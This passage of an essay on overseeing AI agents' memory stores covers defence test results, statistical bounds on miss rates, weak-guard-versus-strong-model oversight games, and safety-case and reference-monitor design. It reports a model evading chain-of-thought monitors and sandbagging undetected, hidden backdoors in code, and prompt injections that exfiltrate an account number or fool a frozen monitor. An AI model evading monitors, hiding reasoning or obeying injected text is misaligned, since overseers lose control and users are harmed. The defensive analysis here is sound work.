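| All four together | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defences made the agent detectably less accurate, but the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 points, so a loss of a point or two could easily have gone undetected. Bhowmik doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes the memories the agent extracts from later turns, and accuracy also varies by chance from one store to another. On one conversation, accuracy differed by 9 points under provenance checking, even though it had blocked nothing.

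Most of what the reranker did also didn't show up in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9 per cent of the questions. In a blind audit of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that gave a reason to withhold them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The reranker judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, so it repeated its mistakes and withheld each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests also giving the reranker the question and the original turn, but he hasn't tested this.

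In an earlier version of the study, the agent with the reranker was 4.4 points less accurate than the agent without it. The two agents ran on different models, though, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

These low false-alarm rates are encouraging, but they come from friendly conversations, which contain little that resembles an attack. An office's correspondence is full of account numbers and instructions, which could trigger more false alarms. Provenance checking could not have raised any alarms, because the software treated every turn as the user's. Bhowmik cites a much worse result from AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent. Even the anomaly detector's rate of 0.4 per cent would produce about 4,000 false alarms in a store of a million items. The friendly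 conversations included no attacks, so the experiment did not measure how often the monitors miss them.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an assessor gives the monitor n harmful items and it passes none of them. If its true miss rate is m and the items are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

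(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A monitor that catches all 100 harmful items in a test could still have a miss rate of 3 per cent. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs about 3,000 harmful items and no misses. If the monitor misses one, the assessor needs about 4,700 items to make the same claim.

The rule also applies to false alarms. Sanitization raised none in 2,250 judgements, but these covered only 750 turns, each judged three times, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 3/750, or 0.4 per cent. Similarly, 3,000 harmful notes made by rewording 30 stories may provide little more evidence than 30 independent notes, which is enough only for a bound of about 10 per cent.

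Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write such a guarantee in the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

In the test with 3,000 items, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. Each possible mistake is weighted by its operational profile, which is the probability that the input comes up in real use. A guarantee therefore holds only if each kind of item is about as common in the test as in use. Suppose a monitor catches every obvious harmful item but misses 20 per cent of the subtle ones. If 5 per cent of the harmful test items are subtle, its measured miss rate will be about 1 per cent. If half of the harmful items in real stores are subtle, its actual miss rate will be 10 per cent.

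Test items that people write are probably too obvious. The assessor needs items that everyone agrees are harmful, which rules out most of the subtle ones. People also write in full sentences, while an agent may store "HP ok → new acct". Someone trying to write a harmful lesson would not write "open, then place", yet routine entries like this made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. Bensalem and colleagues give the same warning about testing cars with simulated images, which may look like photographs but still differ from what a camera records on the road.

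OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. This makes the tests more realistic, but only for failures that somebody noticed.

Taking harmful items from real stores would be better still, but it would take a lot of work. If 100 items in a million are harmful, finding 3,000 means examining 30 million, which takes 500,000 hours at a minute each. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, since nearly everything in an ordinary store is harmless. An operator will therefore usually know the false alarm rate far better than the miss rate, and may be tempted to raise the threshold because only the false alarms are visible.

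A monitor could at least report when an item is unlike anything in its tests. Bensalem and colleagues sketch a way to do this for a neural network. The software records the network's internal features for past decisions, groups similar ones, and draws a box around each group. It marks each box good or bad according to how those decisions turned out. It then accepts a new decision that falls in a good box, rejects one that falls in a bad box, and treats anything outside the boxes as uncertain. An assessor has to estimate how often the boxes are wrong and how often new inputs fall inside them. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates into one guarantee for later work. In a learning system, a growing share of inputs outside the boxes would be a sign that the old test results no longer apply.

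### A monitor weaker than the system it watches

A monitor that reads every item has to run on little compute, so it will often be less capable than the learning system. Etzioni and Etzioni thought a guardian only needs to be capable enough that the system can't outwit it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how capable that is.

They had language models play games in which one player, the Guard, tries to stop another, called Houdini, from getting away with something. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for playing the Guard (E_G) and one for playing Houdini (E_H). The Guard's chance of winning is:

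p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then related skill at each game to general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models based on people's comparisons of their answers. In their model, skill stays flat until a player is able enough to understand the game, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. Skill can rise at different rates for Guards and Houdinis. If it rises faster for Guards, making both sides more capable favours the Guard.

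The last column below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Remain undetected among five villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a working program | 10.0% |
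| Wargames | Escape from a company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than a coin toss, since the judge chooses between two answers.

These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate Guards, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched at a game despite being 400 points apart in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Checking Houdini directly succeeds half the time. With one model halfway between them, each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With two models in between, the chance that every check succeeds falls to 56 per cent, because there are now three checks.

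Backdoor Code is the closest of the games to screening a stored skill, because the Guard reads a program and decides whether it contains something harmful. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no less likely to detect a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it. Even the strongest Houdinis won hardly more than half of their games against the weakest Guards.

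The estimate of 10 per cent for this game is doubtful because the models in the study covered a range of only 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. If more capable Houdinis win because more of their backdoors work, their advantage should stop growing once nearly all their backdoors work, and a straight-line extrapolation would underestimate the Guard's chances. On the other hand, Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors in the study are simpler than real ones. The models are also old, and they acted deceptively because the researchers told them to. A robot that has picked up a bad habit from its owner isn't trying to hide it, so a weak monitor may be better at catching accidental faults than at catching a Houdini.

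Small failure rates add up when a system learns continually. Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life for repeated oversight, the time after which the chance that no check has yet failed drops to one half. If each check fails with probability p and checks take place at intervals of τ:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If a robot updates its weights every night and the monitor lets a disastrous update through once in 1,000 nights, the half-life is 693 nights, or just under two years.

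A more capable system may also reveal less to a monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra can control this text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors in sabotage tasks. According to the passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI ran its tests both with and without an incentive for the model to evade monitoring.

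This evidence is about reasoning; OpenAI did not test stored knowledge. Notes that an agent writes for later use must remain intelligible at least to the agent, but no similar requirement stops a model from leaving a thought out of its reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This difference is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell, and a monitor that detects less raises fewer flags. However, OpenAI's other tests of alignment also improved.

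### What a safety case would have to show

A developer who wants to rely on a monitor has to turn such evidence into a safety case for the whole arrangement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the safety-case method for advanced AI. Six British industries already used it. The developer first describes the complete installation, names the outcomes it must prevent and justifies any assumptions about the setting, then divides the installation into parts and assesses their risks separately and together. The developer can argue that the AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls prevent one, that the AI behaves well although it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers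 vouch for it. A safety case for a monitor is mostly an argument about controls. It must assume that some users and systems will use their best strategy to get past the monitor, and it must still hold as the system learns.

By 2026 companies had begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on frontier models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

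The research is less advanced than these plans suggest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many versions of the safety case didn't state how independent, complete or recent their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

For the monitor of an office assistant that pays invoices, a safety case would have to support at least these claims:

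1. The case describes the system actually in use, including every place where the assistant can store knowledge and every action it may take.
2. The operator has set a limit on harm, such as one payment to a fraudster in ten years.
3. The monitor examines the items it is supposed to examine.
4. The upper bound on its miss rate is low enough, for items like those in real stores and for those the assistant itself accepts.
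5. Somebody deals with the flags before the assistant acts on the items.
6. The evidence is still current.

Logs can support the third claim but not the fourth. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) demonstrates an automatic check on two sample records, each with three risky actions. In one, a payments monitor had scored all three actions. In the other, it had scored only one, skipping a transfer and the deletion of a record, so that sample failed the check. But a log entry shows only that the monitor gave a score, and the score may be wrong.

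For the sixth claim, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends defining in advance what will trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. It also recommends using near misses from daily operation to update the risk estimate. A learning system also needs triggers based on what it learns, such as the first item of a new kind.

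Suppose the office's assistant takes in 100 harmful items a year. The monitor examines 90 per cent of them in time and misses 5 per cent of those, so 14.5 get through. If one in 50 of these leads to a payment to a fraudster, the office can expect 0.29 such payments a year, or about one every three and a half years, which exceeds the limit of one in ten years. Even if the monitor caught every harmful item it examined in time, the other ten would still lead to one such payment every five years, so the operator has to improve coverage or add another safeguard. A check before each payment would be enough if it stopped two-thirds of the fraudulent payments that get past the monitor.

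## Who oversees the monitor

A monitor that can read and delete everything an office assistant has learned could do damage of its own, by mistake or because somebody misuses it. A second monitor could watch the first, but it would have the same weakness. The objection runs as follows:

1. Judging whether knowledge could lead to harm requires understanding it, and only a capable system can do that.
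2. A capable system can itself go wrong.
3. A system that can go wrong and has control over something important needs a monitor.
4. So the monitor needs a monitor, that one needs another, and the chain never ends.

*Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks methods of checking the reasoning of language models, calls the problem of who oversees the monitor "trust recursion" and summarizes it as "Every judge needs a judge". The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guardians. In *Keeping AI Legal*, a companion to their proposal for AI Guardians, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) admit that they have "no new answer" to his question.

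### Where the chain could end

Their circuit breaker is a reply to the claim that only a capable system can do the job. It works because every fault it guards against raises the current. The bookkeeper's look-up program has a similar advantage, since the money has to go to some account, whatever story the fraudster tells. But much harmful knowledge, such as an agent's habit of buying high ratings with refunds, has no single sign that a simple monitor could always check for. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni also write that guardians will have to become smarter as the systems they oversee improve. A circuit breaker doesn't have to improve when the household buys a better computer, so the comparison can't cover all their guardians.

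One reply to the claim that a capable system can go wrong is to use a monitor that does not learn. A frozen monitor can't pick up a harmful lesson after its release, and its developers' tests remain informative about it. But it keeps the faults it was released with, and the texts it reads keep changing. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of security in AI agents, points out that a model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent controls. If a note claims that the security team has already approved a supplier, a frozen monitor may accept the claim every time. A frozen monitor also falls behind as the learning system acquires new kinds of knowledge. The developer can replace it every few months with a newer frozen version, but then somebody has to test each version.

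In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni argue that the people who build and use AI systems should have the final say over both the systems and their guardians, because they will have to answer for the systems. They also say every guardian should have an off switch. People can go wrong too, but the proposal assumes that societies already have ways of dealing with those who do, such as dismissal and the courts.

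In *Keeping AI Legal*, a passenger may override a self-driving car, but a guardian may pull the car over if the passenger then behaves dangerously. A footnote reconciles this with human authority by noting that the passenger can't override the guardian while using the car, but can always stop using the car. An office can likewise stop using its assistant. But if it switches off only the monitor, the assistant keeps learning unwatched, so the monitor's off switch should also stop the assistant from saving new items.

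The chain can also end because each link has less to do than the one before. The monitor has to judge a million notes, but the person who checks the monitor can judge a sample of its verdicts, and a third person only has to confirm that somebody took the sample. *Grading the Graders* cites Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, to show that no method can end the chain for every question. But for a narrow enough question, the last link can be a program so simple that people can prove it correct.

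### Three conditions from computer security

Computer security has had a standard for such a program since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that decides on every request to use a protected resource. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists the three classical conditions for one. Applied to a knowledge store, they are:

- Always consulted: the learning system has no way to write to the store or read from it without going through the reference monitor.
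- Tamper-proof: the learning system can't change the reference monitor or its rules.
- Verifiable: the reference monitor is small and definite enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

A rule in the learning system's own instructions fails the second condition in practice. *Ring-0 by Default* explains that this happens because the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, and that text can override the rule.

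*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows what verification can achieve. In its example, an agent knows its user's account number and has to summarize an email. The email contains a hidden instruction to open a web address that includes the account number, which would send the number to the attacker. A small monitor prevents this by blocking the agent from opening web pages as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted.

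Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the twin wouldn't leak. He proves that the agent is secure, whatever its plan, if, when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single action and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. A computer checked the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long.

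The timing of the withdrawal matters especially for systems that learn. Dongol shows that it is not enough to withdraw the tools after the agent reads the email but before it looks up anything secret, because the agent may already hold secrets from an earlier session.

Dongol can prove so much about his monitor because it never has to interpret the email. The definition of security doesn't cover usefulness. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every action is trivially secure, so somebody has to check separately that the agent can still do its work.

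A monitor of harmful knowledge has to understand what it reads. An operator could meet the first two conditions by routing every new note through a large language model on a separate computer, but nobody can verify the model's billions of weights. A page of code can meet all three conditions, but it can't recognize that a note about a key and a note about a holiday would together help a burglar.

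### A small gate with a large adviser

One compromise is to split the monitor into a small gate of fixed checks, which decides, and a large learned judge, which advises it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends this for agents that rewrite their own instructions. A language model reviews only what depends on meaning, such as whether a new example teaches the agent to reason or just gives it a case from the training set. The model can't approve anything that the fixed checks reject.

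*Tether* (2026) applies a similar split to agents that type commands into a computer. One component works out what a command would do, and a separate, formally verified one applies the policy. The developers can improve the first without repeating the proofs about the second. But the proofs don't guarantee that the first component interprets commands correctly. If it mistakes a command that deletes files for one that lists them, the second will apply the policy as if the command only listed files.

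*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives its adviser, an optional classifier, very little power. The software lets an agent carry out an operation only if the agent has permission for the resource, the operation is within the limits of the task, a fixed policy or a person has approved it, and there is enough budget left. The classifier can report findings and its confidence in them, but its output format has no field for "allow" or "deny". A finding can send a request to a person or block automatic approval, but it can't replace a missing permission or cause a final refusal by itself.

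In tests of the whole system, Zhang reports no unauthorized effects in 119 cases and no false refusals in another 119. The true rates could be as high as 2.5 per cent even if the cases were independent, which they may not be, since they came from only 33 tasks. The classifier is off by default, so the results are mainly evidence about the fixed rules.

### Authority in one direction

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a legal architecture for AI agents in which a machine-learned overseer can refuse an act but never approve one. The responsible people write clauses in advance, and a rule engine checks each act against them before it takes effect. The engine can allow the act, refuse it, refer it to a person, or forward it to wherever the missing information is. When a person decides a doubtful case, the software records the decision, and the overseer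 trains on these records. The overseer may then refuse an act, narrow the agent's authority or demand further approval where that person probably would have done so. It may not allow anything the clauses forbid, and a person must still approve doubtful cases.

If the verdicts run from "allow" through "ask a person" to "refuse", then:

final verdict = the stricter of the engine's verdict and the overseer's

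An act goes ahead only if both the rules and the overseer allow it, so adding the overseer can stop harmful acts that the rules miss, but it can also stop harmless ones that the rules allow. Suppose the rules miss 40 per cent of harmful acts and stop 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, while the overseer misses 10 per cent and stops 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4 per cent and stop 1.1 per cent. If the overseer breaks down and allows everything, the miss rate rises to 40 per cent, the same as with the rules alone. If it breaks down and refuses everything, all the office's work stops.

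This weakens the regress argument without refuting it. Nobody has to worry that the overseer will unlock something the rules have locked. But an operator who needs a miss rate of 4 per cent depends on the overseer to reach it, and so still has to check the overseer.

Authority can also widen. If the records show that a person always approves a certain kind of act, the overseer may propose a change to the clauses, and once the person accepts it, the engine allows such acts without asking. Someone who has been approving requests by reflex will probably accept the proposal by reflex too. Blycha and colleagues anticipate adding the overseer but have not tested it.

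*EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents, is more restrictive. In it, a model's judgement alone can raise a result from "pass" to "review" but never to "block". An automatic block requires direct evidence of what the agent did, so, by design, some failures have to wait for a person. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm could occur during the wait. The overseer should be able to hold a suspicious payment at night, when nobody is there to review it, because releasing it in the morning would do little harm, while money already sent could be impossible to recover.

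### The harm in refusing

A monitor's refusal is unsafe when doing nothing would cause harm. A monitor for a hospital assistant might mistake a genuine note about a penicillin allergy for a planted one and quarantine it before a doctor writes a prescription. In business, a wrongful refusal can put a company in breach of contract. Blycha and colleagues therefore want both parties to a contract to limit how far the overseer may narrow an agent's authority.

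A monitor can also refuse the wrong request. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the approval covers the next message the agent sends, whatever it contains. A hidden instruction makes the agent send private data first. That uses up the approval, so the monitor lets the private data out and then refuses the user's reply. If the approval covered only the exact text of the reply, the monitor would block the private data.

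Removing a permission can only reduce what an agent is allowed to do, but deleting a protective item of knowledge, such as an instruction to ask for confirmation, can make the agent more dangerous. A learned overseer that may delete knowledge but never add it could therefore still cause the harm that this one-way authority is meant to prevent. It would be safer to let the overseer restrict how the assistant uses an item, for example by barring a note from influencing payments, and to leave deletion to a person. The gate could also refuse to remove any rule on a protected list.

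### What the monitor can see and change

To discover that the notes about the key and the holiday would help a burglar, a monitor has to work out for itself what they reveal together. It could infer other secrets in the same way. *Keeping AI Legal* describes a bank's program that infers that a borrower has cancer from purchases of a wig, vitamin supplements and a lot of soap. Etzioni and Etzioni would ban using harmless information to derive sensitive information. A monitor that searches for dangerous combinations could hardly comply, though it could discard any inferences unrelated to its list of harms.

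The people who run guardian programs have motives and interests of their own. An employer, for example, could use an office assistant's monitor to find out who is looking for another job. This weakens the argument that guardians threaten privacy less than human inspectors do, because programs have no motives or interests.

Etzioni and Etzioni also explain why free societies don't want every law fully enforced. Nearly everyone breaks some law, so a search warrant has to specify what the police are looking for, and they may not search for just any offence. A monitor that reads a family's robot every night for anything illegal would be doing that kind of unrestricted search. Allowing it to report only a short list of serious harms would address this, but would also lower its coverage.

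The operator can also limit what the monitor sees. For dealings between companies, Blycha and colleagues propose three levels of visibility: everything, only descriptive data with the values encrypted, or only cryptographic commitments that reveal no content. A monitor at the middle level could check where a note came from but couldn't judge what it means. Running the monitor on the family's own equipment, and letting only its verdicts leave the house, would probably limit it less.

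Even a monitor's verdicts can reveal information. Dongol describes a monitor that allows a message only if it exactly matches the reply the user approved. An attacker gets the agent to try sending a secret. If the secret matches the approved reply, the message goes out one step early, so an attacker who can time messages learns whether they match.

Whoever controls the store also controls what the learning system believes. Suppose a manufacturer runs the monitor for a robot it sells, and has the monitor remove every note saying that the manufacturer's own filters clog within a month. The robot will keep recommending the filters, and the owner will see nothing odd. Etzioni and Etzioni imagine an auditor program that checks whether financial software steers customers towards investments in which its developers have a stake. An outside auditor could test a monitor for the same kind of bias by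 giving it pairs of notes that differ only in the company they name, and comparing which ones it removes.

### Who is responsible for what

"Human authority" has to mean particular people with particular jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight of AI into at least three layers. Their framework came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. For the monitor of an office assistant, the layers might look like this:

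| Layer | Who | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bookkeeper | Each quarantined note | Release it or confirm the quarantine |
| Systemic | Engineer who maintains the monitor | Error rates and complaints over weeks | Change thresholds, retrain or replace the monitor |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Logs, contracts and privacy rules | Order changes or suspend the monitor |

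In the framework, overseers need relevant information that they can notice and interpret, and the authority, skill and time to act on it. A flag that reads "New account number, from an email, not in the supplier register" shows the bookkeeper what to check, while "risk 0.83" gives her nothing to interpret. When the researchers tried their template on a hiring system, they found that responsibility could get lost between its two official overseers.

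Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and can make the overseer a scapegoat for other people's decisions. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, productivity targets can reward them for accepting whatever the machine proposes, and they lose expertise they no longer use. Blycha and colleagues propose a system that would respond to too many referrals by automatically narrowing the agent's authority or requiring a second approver. It would also record each approval under a person's name. That makes careless approvals traceable, but they concede that their architecture can't ensure that people think carefully about the referrals they receive.

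None of these three should decide alone what counts as harm. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* separates values that a community enforces by law, such as the ban on theft, from those it leaves to each person, such as whether to give to charity. Under that division, legislators would decide that no household robot may help a burglar, and the family would decide whether its own robot may remember what guests say about politics. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that combines several authorities by checking each act against the permissions the owner has delegated, the owner's written rules of conduct and the terms of the site where the agent is acting. The method resolves conflicts cautiously. However, each added authority is another source of wrongful refusals.

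Both the assistant's owner and outsiders should be able to appeal the monitor's decisions. If the monitor wrongly flags a change of bank as fraud, Harlow Plumbing doesn't get paid, and it can't contest the quarantine unless someone tells it. Someone other than the engineer who set the threshold should hear the appeal.

An appeal also needs a record of what happened. For each decision, the log should contain the item's provenance, the versions of the policy and the monitor, the verdict, the action taken, and the name of any person involved. Blycha and colleagues would also store a digest of whatever the evaluator read. A digest is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. It can prove which note the monitor judged without revealing the note. But nobody can reconstruct a deleted note from its digest, so the operator has to keep a sealed copy until the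 appeal deadline has passed.

Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to his system's database can alter its records. The remedy is to give evidence to someone the administrator doesn't control. The software in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* issues a signed receipt for every decision. If the monitor sends these receipts to the owner, the operator can't secretly remove a decision from the log, because the owner has proof that the monitor made that decision.
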